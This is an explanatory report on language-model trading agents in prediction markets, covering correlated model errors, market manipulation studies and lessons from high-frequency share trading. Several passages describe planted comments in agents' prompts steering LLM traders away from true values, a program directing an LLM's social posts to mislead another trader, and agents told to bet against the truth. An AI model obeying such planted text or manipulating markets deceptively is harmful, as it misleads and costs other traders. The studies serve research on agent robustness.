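Developers usually finish training a model by showing it pairs of answers and teaching it to favour the preferred one. Begin and colleagues tested whether this step makes copies of a model more alike by comparing published versions of three models from before and after it. Two were from Tulu 3, an open model family from the research institute AllenAI, and the third was a version of Llama 3 from Princeton. The last column applies the formula to ten copies.

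| Model | Error correlation, before → after | Accuracy, before → after | Worth of ten copies, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 → 0.80 | 64% → 67% | 1.7 → 1.2 |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 → 0.75 | 68% → 78% | 1.9 → 1.3 |
| Princeton's Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.18 → 0.64 | 54% → 59% | 3.8 → 1.5 |

The comparison is good evidence that preference training raises the correlation, but a higher correlation doesn't necessarily mean worse forecasts. A model that guesses at random makes uncorrelated errors, and the Princeton model was close to guessing before this training. Training that makes a model give its most likely answer more consistently removes random errors, which raises both the correlation and the accuracy. Each copy of the larger Tulu model became ten points more accurate, so an owner who runs one agent would want the trained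 version, but a market gains less from each additional copy.

Adding randomness back can also reduce the correlation, but with similar side effects. When the researchers raised Llama's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, from 0.3 to 1.5, the correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.21, but accuracy fell from 71% to 62%.

### How much a mix of models helps

Using different models is a better remedy. In tests of four families of small models, Begin and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.68 between copies of one model and 0.40 between models from different families. If every agent came from a different family, ten agents would therefore be worth 2.2 independent forecasters. If five agents ran on Llama and five on Qwen, 20 of the 45 pairs would still share a model, and on these averages the group would be worth about 1.7. Giving ten copies of Llama different roles, such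 as sceptic or domain expert, lowered their correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy.

Other tests of mixing models have been less encouraging. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested up to 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. In three of the four question sets, averaging across models shrank the bias by 4% or less, though it would have shrunk by a factor of nearly four if the models' biases had been independent. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than models from different families.

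Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, but this is not comparable with Begin's 0.40 because Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 or 0. On this measure, two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have a correlation of 1, because the outcome alone would determine both errors. The models also could not search for news, which trading agents usually can. More importantly, all three models overestimated the chance of Yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Agents with that bias would all tend to buy Yes, whichever company made them.

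Newer models still benefit somewhat from being combined with different ones. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, searched for the best combination of five forecasts on 113 questions from a forecasting tournament. It used two forecasts from a model specially trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok was only the third most accurate model individually, but it was the hardest to replace because its forecasts differed most from those of the other general-purpose models. Excluding Grok lowered the score by 1.7 points, compared with less than 0.1 for GPT-5 or Gemini, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. The gains are probably somewhat exaggerated, since the researchers chose and scored the combination on the same questions.

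Models that trade differently from one another may become harder to find as models improve. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between price and value. The remaining parts were more alike between more capable models, and sharing a developer made no significant difference. They estimate that combining even an unlimited number of models would remove only about half the variance of this remainder, about as much as combining two independent models. Some of the remainder may be a sensible response to price trends and analysts' views, which the scenarios also varied. The statistical test is also weaker than its 21 pairs suggest, because they came from only seven models.

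### When every agent reads the same false story

A shared error can come from outside the model. Ross and colleagues simulated a market for one asset whose value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a small Gemini model replaced traders who bought and sold at random. Agents saw a noisy estimate of the value, and the more agents there were, the more closely the price followed it.

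The researchers then added eight comments to every agent's prompt in every round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. In markets with only agents, the average gap between price and value rose to five to seven times the gap in markets with only random traders. Sonnet's orders moved the price towards the true value 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were vague and mixed.

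The comments also instructed agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the test partly measured obedience. An agent on a real exchange would see other sources and might notice the contradiction. But a mix of models would not have helped, because every agent read the same comments. A manipulator may therefore find it cheaper to plant a story than to buy contracts. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* summarises an experiment in which a trading program learned to direct a language model's posts on a simulated social network to mislead a trader that followed public sentiment. This raised the program's profit by about 50%.

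### Hanson's case for manipulators

Hanson, who invented the LMSR, argues in the blog post *Rah Price Manipulators* that people who try to rig a market make its prices more accurate on average. He was replying to a writer who feared that coal and oil companies would manipulate a market on climate change. Hanson agreed that a manipulator's purchase raises the price if everyone else's orders stay the same. But in his view, traders who know that manipulators may be present expect to win money from them, so they trade more and do more research, which improves the price.

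Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, model manipulation in a version of the Kyle market. Their manipulator cares about the price as well as profit, and the others do not know what price it wants. The other traders allow for its average target, so that average does not affect the price. The unpredictable variation in its target works like additional random trading, which makes information more profitable and can lead more traders to acquire it.

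The Kyle market's arithmetic shows how this works. When I informed traders compete, the price closes I / (I + 1) of the gap between the public estimate and the true value. If the value has a standard deviation of 1 and the random orders have a standard deviation of s, each informed trader expects to earn

s / (√I · (I + 1))

Suppose it costs 0.20 per round to become informed, and a manipulator with an unknown target raises s from 1 to 1.5.

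| | Without a manipulator | With a manipulator |
|---|---|---|
| Profit each, before research costs, with two informed traders | 0.236 | 0.354 |
| Profit each, before research costs, with three | 0.144 | 0.217 |
| Profit each, before research costs, with four | 0.100 | 0.150 |
| Number who find research worthwhile | 2 | 3 |
| Share of the gap that the price closes | 67% | 75% |

The manipulator pays for the third trader's research through its own losses, and the price becomes more accurate.

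### What the argument needs

Hanson calls this a reasonable presumption, not a guarantee. It holds only if rivals can find out the truth for less than their expected profit, have money to trade on it, and do not all make the same mistake.

Research is less worthwhile in a thin market. In the earlier LMSR example, correcting a ten-point error earns about $2 on average when b is 100, but only 20 cents when b is 10. If checking the facts costs an agent 50 cents in model fees, correcting the price is profitable only in the deeper market. Pushing the price also costs a tenth as much in the thin market, which gives a manipulator with a political motive good reason to choose it.

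Informed traders need capital because they must place larger orders to offset the manipulator. In the Kyle example, two informed traders would have to raise their orders by half to keep the price as accurate as before. Traders who have learned to keep their orders small, like those in Dou's simulations, are less likely to raise them.

Shared errors undermine the last requirement. Suppose the true probability is 50%, but every copy of a popular model estimates 60%. If a manipulator pushes the price to 60%, these agents have no reason to trade against it. Adding more such agents doesn't add informed traders in Hanson's sense. A trader with a different and better source of information could profit from both the manipulator and the agents, but it would need enough money to outweigh them.

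### How much capital it takes

Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, simulated an election market with 100 well-informed traders and one very rich trader, or whale, that always overvalued the contract. The traders followed fixed rules and involved no language models. Each placed an order in proportion to its budget and to the difference between its own estimate and the price. The price stops moving when purchases equal sales, which happens at the average estimate weighted by money. If the whale holds a share w of the capital,

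price error = w · whale's error

A whale that holds 40% of the capital and values a 50% chance at 60% therefore moves the price to 54%. Smart and colleagues found that a whale needed roughly this share to cause a price error that stood out from the market's ordinary fluctuations. While the price was wrong, informed traders made more money, as Hanson would expect.

The same arithmetic applies when agents share an error without trying to manipulate the price. If copies of one model hold 60% of the capital and all overestimate a probability by 10 percentage points, the price is 6 points too high.

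The simulation may overstate how well the market resists whales, because the traders' information was independent. The researchers also let traders copy the market price. Moderate copying had little effect on how quickly the price recovered, but when traders relied entirely on the price, recovery slowed and the price began to swing back and forth.

### Language models that bet against the truth

Begin and colleagues ran the only one of these manipulation tests that used language-model agents in a betting market. They told some of their ten agents to identify the correct answer and bet against it. For comparison, they had similar groups debate the questions instead of trading.

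| Truthful agents | Adversaries | Market accuracy | Debate accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 68% | 74% |
| 5 | 5 | 59% | 67% |
| 2 | 8 | 59% | 50% |
| 1 | 9 | 60% | 44% |

The market held up better than debate when most agents were adversaries, but the adversaries were not very competent. A competent adversary would be wrong whenever a truthful agent was right, so the correlation between their errors would be close to −0.70. The actual correlation was only −0.33, which suggests that the small model often failed to follow the adversarial instruction. Adversaries that lost money also had less of it to bet on later questions. The result therefore gives little idea of what nine capable manipulators with fresh funds could do.

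In a second test, software cancelled an adversary's bet whenever the correct answer's price was above 65 cents. With eight adversaries, accuracy rose from 55% to 77%. Begin and colleagues call this self-deterrence, arguing that overturning a confident market is expensive. But the researchers' software blocked the bets, and the agents did not choose to hold back.

The rule also reveals information about the correct answer, since applying it requires knowing that answer. It lets adversaries trade only when the market is wrong. If the model is mistaken, an adversary that bets against its own belief pushes the price towards the correct answer. This probably explains how a market of mostly adversaries beat a truthful agent working alone.

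All of these results come from models with at most 70 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading ones, and from questions with two possible answers, where the correct one was already known. The fixed betting rule also kept agents from planning their trades or reasoning about their rivals. The agents nearly always said they were 90% to 100% confident, so they bet heavily whether or not they knew the answer.

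### Pushing prices in real markets

In the largest field test, *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) chose 817 markets on Manifold, a site that ran on play money convertible into charitable donations. In each market, they randomly either bought enough Yes to raise the price by 5 percentage points, bought enough No to lower it by 5, or did nothing. Manifold uses an automated pricing formula, and its traders include both people and many bots. The researchers did not record whether any of the bots used language models.

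| Time since the trades | Average gap between the Yes and No groups | Share of the push reversed |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 points | none |
| 1 week | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

After a week, prices had reversed by about half in markets with some trading on the day before the push, but by only a fifth in markets with none. Markets with more traders than the median reversed by 33%, compared with 17% for those with fewer, although this difference could be due to chance. A second experiment used 110 markets with currency redeemable for dollars. A 4-point push cost about $16 on average, and part of the effect on prices was still visible six days later.

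Rasooly and Rozzi's model suggests two reasons why prices don't fully recover. First, traders are cautious and have limited money, so even those who firmly believe the price is wrong only partly correct it. In a simulation with 11 such traders, the price recovered by about 40%. Second, traders may treat the new price as information. When the simulated traders adopted the market price as their own estimate, the price did not recover at all.

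Hanson's claim is about markets where traders know that manipulators may be active, and nobody on Manifold had reason to expect a random 5-point push, so these results do not refute him. But his mechanism depends on other traders correcting the price, and on Manifold they did so slowly and incompletely, especially where few people traded. Earlier evidence was more reassuring. When the economist Colin Camerer placed bets at racetracks in a 1998 experiment, their effect on the odds vanished within about 20 minutes, although he had cancelled the bets after about 12.

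Laboratory experiments with people have also had mixed results. Hanson cites two that found no loss of accuracy. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) found that well-funded manipulators who cared only about moving the price could make it uninformative.

### Changing the outcome instead of the price

Hanson's argument assumes that a manipulator can't affect the event itself. That assumption fails when a contract's payout depends on the price of another asset. Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract, launched in February 2026, pays $1 if Bitcoin's price is higher at the end of the five minutes than at the start. Someone who holds the contract can buy bitcoin in the last few seconds to push up its price and change the result. A trader who bets against the contract because it looks overpriced will then lose money, so traders have no incentive to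 correct the contract's price.

*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) models this as a game across two markets. The manipulator first buys the contract, then trades bitcoin just before the close. Bitcoin market makers can't tell whether a late order comes from a manipulator or from someone with real information, so they adjust their prices less in response. This makes bitcoin cheaper to trade but its price less informative. The market makers adjust even less when manipulation is more frequent, which limits how often it pays. On average, ordinary buyers of the contract receive less than they paid for, and the difference goes to the manipulators and the contract's market makers.

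The data match much of this. After the contract launched, net trading on the exchange Binance in the last ten seconds before each close rose by about 50%. The increase was almost four times as large when the contract was priced near 50 cents, where a small push could decide the result. In those cases, about a quarter of the price change reversed within ten seconds, which would be unlikely if the trades had reflected real news.

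Dai and colleagues classed the 10% of periods with the most unusual late trading as manipulated. In these periods, when late trades went against a side the market had given at least a 90% chance of winning, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal periods. Part of this difference is automatic, because any large late price move will overturn some results. The researchers identified 821 accounts as likely manipulators because those accounts profited in these periods, so their $8.2 million gain there is not independent evidence. Innocent trading does not so easily explain why the same accounts only broke even in other periods, or why the pattern largely disappeared after Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price.

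The public record does not show whether any of these accounts belonged to language-model agents. An agent that checks the market every 15 minutes could not carry out a ten-second push, but it could lose a bet because of one. Better reasoning about Bitcoin would not protect it, because a push in the last few seconds could make a correct forecast wrong.

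## What high-frequency trading in shares showed

Share trading became automated long before language models could bet, and economists have studied the effects in much more detail than anyone has studied betting exchanges. High-frequency trading firms run bots that react to news within millionths of a second. The evidence below comes from those bots and, in one case, human dealers, not from language-model agents.

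### The race to a stale quote

Suppose a maker thinks a share is worth $100.00, so it offers to buy at $99.99 and to sell at $100.01. Prices then jump in a related market, and every firm watching that market learns at the same moment that the share is now worth $100.10. The maker's offer to sell at $100.01 has become a stale quote, an open offer whose price does not yet reflect the news.

The maker sends a message to cancel the offer while other firms send orders to buy at $100.01. The exchange handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If the cancellation comes first, nobody trades. If a buy order comes first, its sender gains 9 cents a share at the maker's expense, and the other firms get a notice that they were too late. Traders call this sniping, and economists call it latency arbitrage. It differs from ordinary adverse selection because the sniper has no private information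 and trades on news that everyone saw.

The maker covers the loss by charging everyone a wider spread. Suppose ordinary investors make N trades of one share for each piece of news, the news moves the share's value by J cents, and the maker always loses the race. If each quote is h cents from the fair price, the maker earns N · h from investors and then loses J − h to the sniper. It breaks even when

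h = J / (N + 1)

With nine ordinary trades and a 10-cent move, h is 1 cent, as in the quotes above. Sniping is this maker's only cost, so without it, competition would reduce the maker's spread to zero.

A fast maker doesn't charge less than a slow one. Suppose the maker is one of five equally fast firms, so it cancels in time in one race out of five. It earns 9 cents from investors and loses 9 cents in the other four races out of five, which leaves an average of 1.8 cents. A firm that only snipes wins 9 cents in one race out of five, which also averages 1.8 cents. If the maker narrowed its spread, it would earn more by sniping instead. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, derive the general result that the spread at which a slow maker breaks even is also the one at which a fast firm is indifferent between quoting and sniping.

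### Why every firm buys speed

Firms buy speed by renting space for their computers next to the exchange's, building microwave links between cities and moving their programs onto specialised chips. The spending is wasteful because only relative speed matters. Suppose two firms compete for $10 million a year in sniping profits, and an upgrade costs $3 million a year. They split the money if they are equally fast; otherwise the faster firm takes all of it. The table gives one firm's yearly profit.

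| | Rival stays slow | Rival upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| Firm stays slow | $5 million | $0 |
| Firm upgrades | $7 million | $2 million |

Each firm earns $2 million more by upgrading, whether or not its rival upgrades. Both therefore upgrade and earn $2 million each, although they would have earned $5 million each if neither had. Aldridge describes the speed race as a prisoner's dilemma of this kind. A third firm could still enter and make about $0.3 million, but a fourth would lose money. With three firms, they would together spend $9 million a year to divide $10 million. Investors pay the same $10 million in every case, because the spread depends on how often news arrives and how far it moves prices, and faster trading doesn't affect either.

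Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, found this pattern in two assets that track the S&P 500 share index, a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York. When the price of one moves before the other, a firm can buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one for a nearly certain profit. The typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the typical profit per unit traded hardly changed, at about 0.08 index points. Years of investment in speed had shortened the opportunities without reducing the total profit available, which Budish et al. estimated at about $75 million a year for this one pair of assets.

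### Races on the London Stock Exchange

Estimates for one pair of assets can't show how much sniping costs a whole market, and ordinary market data omits the firms that lose a race because failed orders don't appear in the order book. Aquilina and colleagues solved both problems by using the exchange's own message records, which Britain's financial regulator obtained using its legal powers. The records cover 2.2 billion messages about shares in 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015.

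The researchers counted a race when at least two participants tried to take the same offer, at least one succeeded and at least one failed, all within a window that averaged about 200 microseconds (millionths of a second). The window was too short for one participant to have been reacting to another.

| | 100 largest companies | Next 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Races per share per day | 537 | 70 |
| Share of trading volume in races | 22% | 17% |
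| Average profit per race | £1.95 | £1.55 |
| Average distance of trade prices from the midpoint | 0.033% | 0.081% |
| Estimated fall in trading costs without races | 20% | 12% |

Chance can't explain these numbers, because if messages about a large company's share had arrived at random, two would have fallen within the same 200 microseconds only once or twice a day. The most common margin between the winner and the first loser was 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the loser's message reached the exchange first, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed the order. The races in a large company's share lasted a total of 0.043 seconds a day, and more than a fifth of the share's trading happened in that time.

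Six firms won 82% of the races. They also supplied the first loser in about 85% of races, as one would expect if the fastest firms are closely matched. They did about 80% of the trading against waiting offers in races but had posted only 42% of those offers. Most of the rest came from slower participants, whose offers were usually taken before they noticed the prices were out of date. These participants tried to cancel in only 8% of the races in which their offers were taken, compared with 35% for the top six.

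Makers lost an average of 0.018% of the value of trades in races and earned about 0.002% on other trades. The resulting cost to investors outside the races was about 53 pence for every £10,000 traded. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that trading costs would be 17% lower without sniping, and that the races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock exchanges.

Both estimates depend on what counts as a race. The saving falls to 7% with a window of 50 microseconds and rises to 42% with one of 3 milliseconds, which is long enough to include firms with less advanced equipment. The global figure ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion and rests on the assumption that other exchanges resemble London in the autumn of 2015. The finding that races are frequent, fast and concentrated among a few firms does not depend on that assumption.

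### What ordinary investors gained

Automation also made trading cheaper, at least in the shares of large companies. The best causal evidence comes from the New York Stock Exchange, which automated its quotes in early 2003. Until then, the exchange's specialists, its official market makers, had updated the best bid and ask by hand. The new software published a quote whenever the order book changed. The exchange switched some shares over earlier than others, so Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2008), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, could compare shares that had switched with those that had not, under the same market conditions.

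The switch to faster updates encouraged more automated trading, and spreads on large companies' shares narrowed. Losses to better-informed traders fell sharply, probably because programs could update their offers when news arrived. Hendershott and colleagues found no significant effect for smaller companies, but the switch affected automated trading less in those shares, so the study may have missed an improvement there.

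Market makers kept part of the benefit. Their revenue, net of losses to informed traders, rose, which surprised Hendershott and colleagues, who had expected automation to bring more competition. They suggest that good programs took time to build, so the first few faced little competition. Makers could also keep part of the 17% saving estimated for London, which would reach investors in full only if competition forced makers to pass it on.

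The two studies measured different kinds of automated trading. Hendershott and colleagues counted electronic messages relative to trading volume, which mostly captures programs that post and cancel offers. Aquilina and colleagues measured the programs that race to take those offers. Programs that post offers can reduce spreads even while the racing programs keep them wider than they need to be. Most of the fall in trading costs came in the 1990s and early 2000s, before firms competed over microseconds, so it doesn't justify the later spending on speed. Aquilina and colleagues consider the cost of the races too small to affect households' retirement decisions, though it adds up for large investors.

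### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, by the staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It traces the crash to an investment company that used a program to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program targeted a selling rate of 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price or time.

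High-frequency firms bought some of the contracts and soon began to resell them, largely to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, which made the selling program sell faster, although there were few new buyers. Futures prices stopped falling after an automatic safeguard halted trading for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return.

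Meanwhile, many market makers in individual shares had withdrawn their quotes. Some sell orders then reached placeholder bids that market makers had never expected to honour, and a few shares sold for a cent each. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. According to research by Kirilenko and colleagues, which Aldridge cites, high-frequency traders amplified the crash but did not trigger it.

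The selling program in the futures market followed its instructions, and the high-frequency bots limited their own risk as their owners intended. The danger arose because the selling program treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb its orders. A language-model agent that relies on trading volume could make the same mistake when much of that volume comes from other agents trading with each other.

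### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The loss on 1 August 2012 at Knight Capital, a large US broker and market maker, had a simpler cause. According to the SEC, the firm had left an unused function in the software that sent its orders to exchanges. When Knight installed new code incorrectly, certain customer orders triggered the old function, which kept sending more orders because it could not detect that an order had already gone through.

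In 45 minutes, Knight's software turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in the shares of 154 companies. According to the SEC's order against the firm, Knight had bought $3.5 billion of shares in 80 of these companies and sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in the other 74 by the time it stopped the software. Knight lost more than $460 million getting rid of these positions.

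WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* reports that Knight's systems sent employees 97 automated emails about an error before trading began. The firm had not designed the emails as alerts, so staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers to put risk controls between their trading software and the exchange, and Knight paid $12 million to settle the case. A limit on total purchases would have capped the loss even if nobody had understood the error. The 15% limit that Zhang and colleagues placed on their Kalshi agents works this way, because ordinary software enforces it regardless of the model's output.

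### Dealers who avoided odd eighths

The clearest case of coordination among market makers involved human dealers on Nasdaq in the early 1990s. Nasdaq was then a network of competing market makers, who quoted most share prices in eighths of a dollar (12.5 cents). *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994), by William Christie and Paul Schultz, examined 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares and found that dealers almost never used odd eighths, such as 1/8 or 3/8, for 70 of them, including Apple. With only even eighths in use, the spread between buying and selling prices could not fall below 25 cents. Christie and Schultz could not explain this by trading activity or other normal influences on spreads, and raised the possibility that dealers were tacitly colluding.

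Newspapers reported the finding on 26 and 27 May 1994. On 27 May, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft began to use odd eighths, and average spreads in those shares fell by nearly half. Dealers in Intel and Apple followed on the next trading day. Such a sudden fall, in the shares of several unrelated companies at once, is hard to explain if the old spreads reflected competition.

Investigators later found evidence that dealers had enforced wide spreads. Dealers had phoned colleagues to complain when they narrowed a spread, and some had refused to trade with them. The US Justice Department settled a civil case with 24 firms in 1996, and dealers paid about $1 billion to settle investors' lawsuits.

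The convention was easy to maintain because it was simple and any breach was visible on everyone's screen, but traders in the Kyle market have to infer cheating from a noisy price. Undercutting also brought a Nasdaq dealer little new business, since many brokers sent their orders to a favoured dealer who promised to match the best quote. In 1997, the SEC began requiring dealers to display customers' offers that beat the dealers' quotes, and spreads fell further.

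### Batch auctions

Budish and colleagues blame the speed race on the rule that exchanges process messages one at a time. They propose frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then executes all compatible orders at a single price. Henning's sandbox market uses the same kind of call auction, but the proposal would repeat it many times a second.

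In the earlier example, a maker whose quote became stale at the start of the interval would have a tenth of a second to cancel, a very long time for a bot. If it failed, the four other firms would all want to buy its shares at $100.01. Arriving first would not help them, so they would bid the price up to about $100.10, and the maker would receive what its shares were worth.

Budish and colleagues expect narrower spreads and more offers in the book as a result. Budish, Cramton and Shim add in a letter to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission that the greater depth should make small flash crashes less likely.

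The main drawback of periodic auctions is delay, because no trade can set a new price between them. The interval has to be long enough to prevent sniping without leaving prices out of date. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (Adadurov, Airapetian and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Fricke and Gerig that an interval of a few seconds is best for a typical large US share.

Taiwan has the most experience with batches. Its stock exchange shortened the interval between them from 25 seconds to 5 between 2010 and 2014, which improved the market overall but had mixed effects on price accuracy. In 2020, the exchange replaced batches with continuous trading. A study by Lee and colleagues, cited by Aldridge, found that trading then became cheaper and prices more accurate for small and medium-sized companies, with little change in accuracy for large ones. Fast traders gained most, and individual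 investors in smaller shares lost more than before.

Aldridge treats these results as evidence that batch auctions slow the spread of information, especially in thinly traded shares. But Taiwan's 5-second interval is 50 times as long as the tenth of a second that Budish and colleagues suggest, so the Taiwanese results are weak evidence about the effect of very short intervals. Several European exchanges run batch auctions alongside continuous trading, but a regulator's review found that 99.9% of orders in these auctions were tied to prices from elsewhere, so they don't test how well batch auctions would work as a market's main source of prices.

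### Speed bumps and who profits from speed

A speed bump delays some messages but keeps trading continuous. The US exchange IEX holds every incoming order for 350 microseconds. A delay that applies equally to cancellations and purchases does not change which arrives first, but IEX also offers orders whose prices follow the best quotes on other exchanges. IEX updates these prices without the delay, so they are already up to date when a sniper's order arrives.

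Other designs delay only takers, which gives makers time to cancel. Cboe, the London Metal Exchange and ICE Futures proposed speed bumps in 2019. Takers object that a maker can then withdraw an offer just as somebody tries to accept it.

A delay on one exchange may also shift losses to makers on other exchanges. The Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced a delay for most takers in 2015. Chen, Foley and colleagues found in *The Value of a Millisecond* (2017) that its makers then lost less to informed traders, but makers on competing exchanges lost more. A theoretical model by Brolley and Cimon, which Adadurov and colleagues cite, similarly predicts that informed traders will concentrate on the exchange without a delay.

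Exchanges have a financial reason to avoid both remedies. They sell fast data feeds and space beside their computers, and these products would lose much of their value if being first no longer mattered. Trading fees bring in relatively little. In the London data, busy takers paid the exchange 0.0015% of a trade's value and makers paid nothing, while race profits averaged 0.0042% of all trading.

Budish, Lee and Shim (2019), in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, ask why a new exchange doesn't win customers by offering batch auctions. In their model, such an exchange would attract trade, but established exchanges could then copy the design and compete away its fees. An entrant that expects this has little reason to pay the cost of starting, so competition between exchanges may not end the race for speed unless a regulator steps in.

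### What carries over to thin betting markets

Some of the dangers are smaller in betting. Knight could build up positions worth billions of dollars within minutes because it did not have to pay for each purchase in advance. On Polymarket, buyers pay in full when they trade, so a faulty agent can lose no more than its account holds. But an agent with a modest account can take every offer in a thin market, so a faulty one can still cause a small crash.

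Betting markets share some of the conditions that helped Nasdaq dealers keep spreads wide. Quotes are public, rivals are familiar, and price steps are coarse for unlikely events, where 1 cent can be a tenth of a contract's price. Agents could settle on a simple rule, such as never quoting a spread below 4 cents, and each would see at once if another broke it. But unlike on the old Nasdaq, a better offer gets the next order. A wide spread can therefore last only if newcomers find the market too small or too risky to enter, which is more likely in an obscure market than in a busy one.

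The stale-quote race needs only public news and an exchange that handles messages one at a time, so it carries over fully to betting markets. It can cost each maker much more there than in shares, because price jumps (J in the formula h = J / (N + 1)) are large and ordinary trades (N) are few. Suppose a goal raises a team's chance of winning from 50% to 75%. With 24 ordinary trades per goal, a maker breaks even by quoting 1 cent from the fair price. With only one, it has to quote 12.5 cents away, bidding 37.5 cents and asking 62.5. Spreads that wide are common on Polymarket, though a lack of interested makers can also produce them.

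The profit from speed, by contrast, falls when trading volume falls. In London, daily race profits rose and fell closely with volume. At London's rate, an event with $20,000 of trading over its lifetime would yield 84 cents in race profits. Betting prices jump further than share prices, but even a rate 100 times as high would yield only $84, too little to justify building a microwave link. However, a firm that has already built a fast bot can run it in thousands of markets, so low volume in each one doesn't guarantee safety from fast bots.

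Data on the cryptocurrency ether suggest how exposed a language-model agent is to traders with newer prices when it leaves offers in place between decisions. Adadurov and colleagues compared market makers that update their prices every 12 seconds with ones that do so every second. The slower maker could match the faster one's spread only by turning away at least 84.5% of the orders from traders who had seen a newer price. If prices moved in a smooth random walk, typical moves would grow with the square root of time, and the figure would be 1 − 1/√12, or about 71%. The actual figure is higher because ether's price often stands still and then jumps.

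An agent that updates every 15 minutes is 900 times slower than the one-second maker. Even under the random-walk rule, it would have to reject 1 − 1/√900, or about 97%, of these orders, but a maker in an ordinary order book can't reject any.

A delay of a second or two lets a fast maker cancel its stale offer but doesn't help an agent that will not look at the market for another ten minutes. A batch auction could protect even that agent if at least two bots bid against each other for its stale offer. In the thinnest markets there may be only one such bot, which could still buy at the old price. Batches would also have to last long enough to collect several orders, which could take hours in a market with a few trades a day. Polymarket has relied on delays and taker fees instead of batch auctions.

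## The race between bots on betting exchanges

Polymarket's fastest contracts are bets on whether a cryptocurrency, usually Bitcoin, will rise or fall over the next five or fifteen minutes. Their value changes with every move in Bitcoin's price, which anyone can watch on the large crypto exchanges. A bot that reads the price sooner can therefore trade against slower traders' outdated quotes, as happens in stock markets. During 2026, Polymarket changed the rules of these contracts several times to make such trades less profitable. Most of the evidence below concerns bots whose design is unknown.

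| Date in 2026 | Change to the short crypto contracts |
|---|---|
| 5 January | Takers start to pay a fee on 15-minute contracts |
| 12 February | Five-minute contracts open, with the same fee |
| Uncertain | A 500-millisecond delay on takers' orders reportedly ends |
| 5 June | Takers can no longer cancel during a 250-millisecond delay |
| 7 August | Contracts settle on an average price instead of a single one |
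| 14 August | The averaging period for five-minute contracts doubles to 60 seconds |
| 17 August | The taker delay falls to 50 milliseconds |
| 4 September | The taker delay rises to 150 milliseconds |
| 20 November | New fee rates and rebates take effect |

Polymarket's *Predictions Changelog* (2026) lists all of these changes except the end of the 500-millisecond delay and the ban on cancelling. The evidence for those two comes from press reports.

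### Fees against fast takers

Before January, trading was free, and bots exploited short lags between Polymarket's prices and those on crypto exchanges. They bought when the odds were near even and sold moments later, once the price had caught up. According to *Polymarket Introduces Dynamic Fees to Curb Latency Arbitrage in Short-Term Crypto Markets* (Chepkova, 2026), at least one account made thousands of these trades in a month and very rarely lost.

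The taker fee that Polymarket introduced in response is highest at even odds, where these bots were most active. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) gives the formula for a contract bought at price p:

fee per contract = f · p · (1 − p)

Here f is the category's fee rate. Dai and colleagues put the peak fee on five-minute contracts at 1.56% when the contracts opened and about 1.80% from the end of March. If these are percentages of the $1 payout, the later value of f was 7.2%, which gives the following fees.

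| Price | Fee per contract | Fee as a share of the price |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 0.34 cents | 6.8% |
| 50 cents | 1.80 cents | 3.6% |
| 95 cents | 0.34 cents | 0.4% |

Chepkova reports a fee of about 3.15% on a 50-cent contract in January, about twice Polymarket's figure of 1.56%. The figures nearly agree if Polymarket's is a percentage of the $1 payout and Chepkova's is a percentage of the price, since 1.56 cents is 3.1% of 50 cents.

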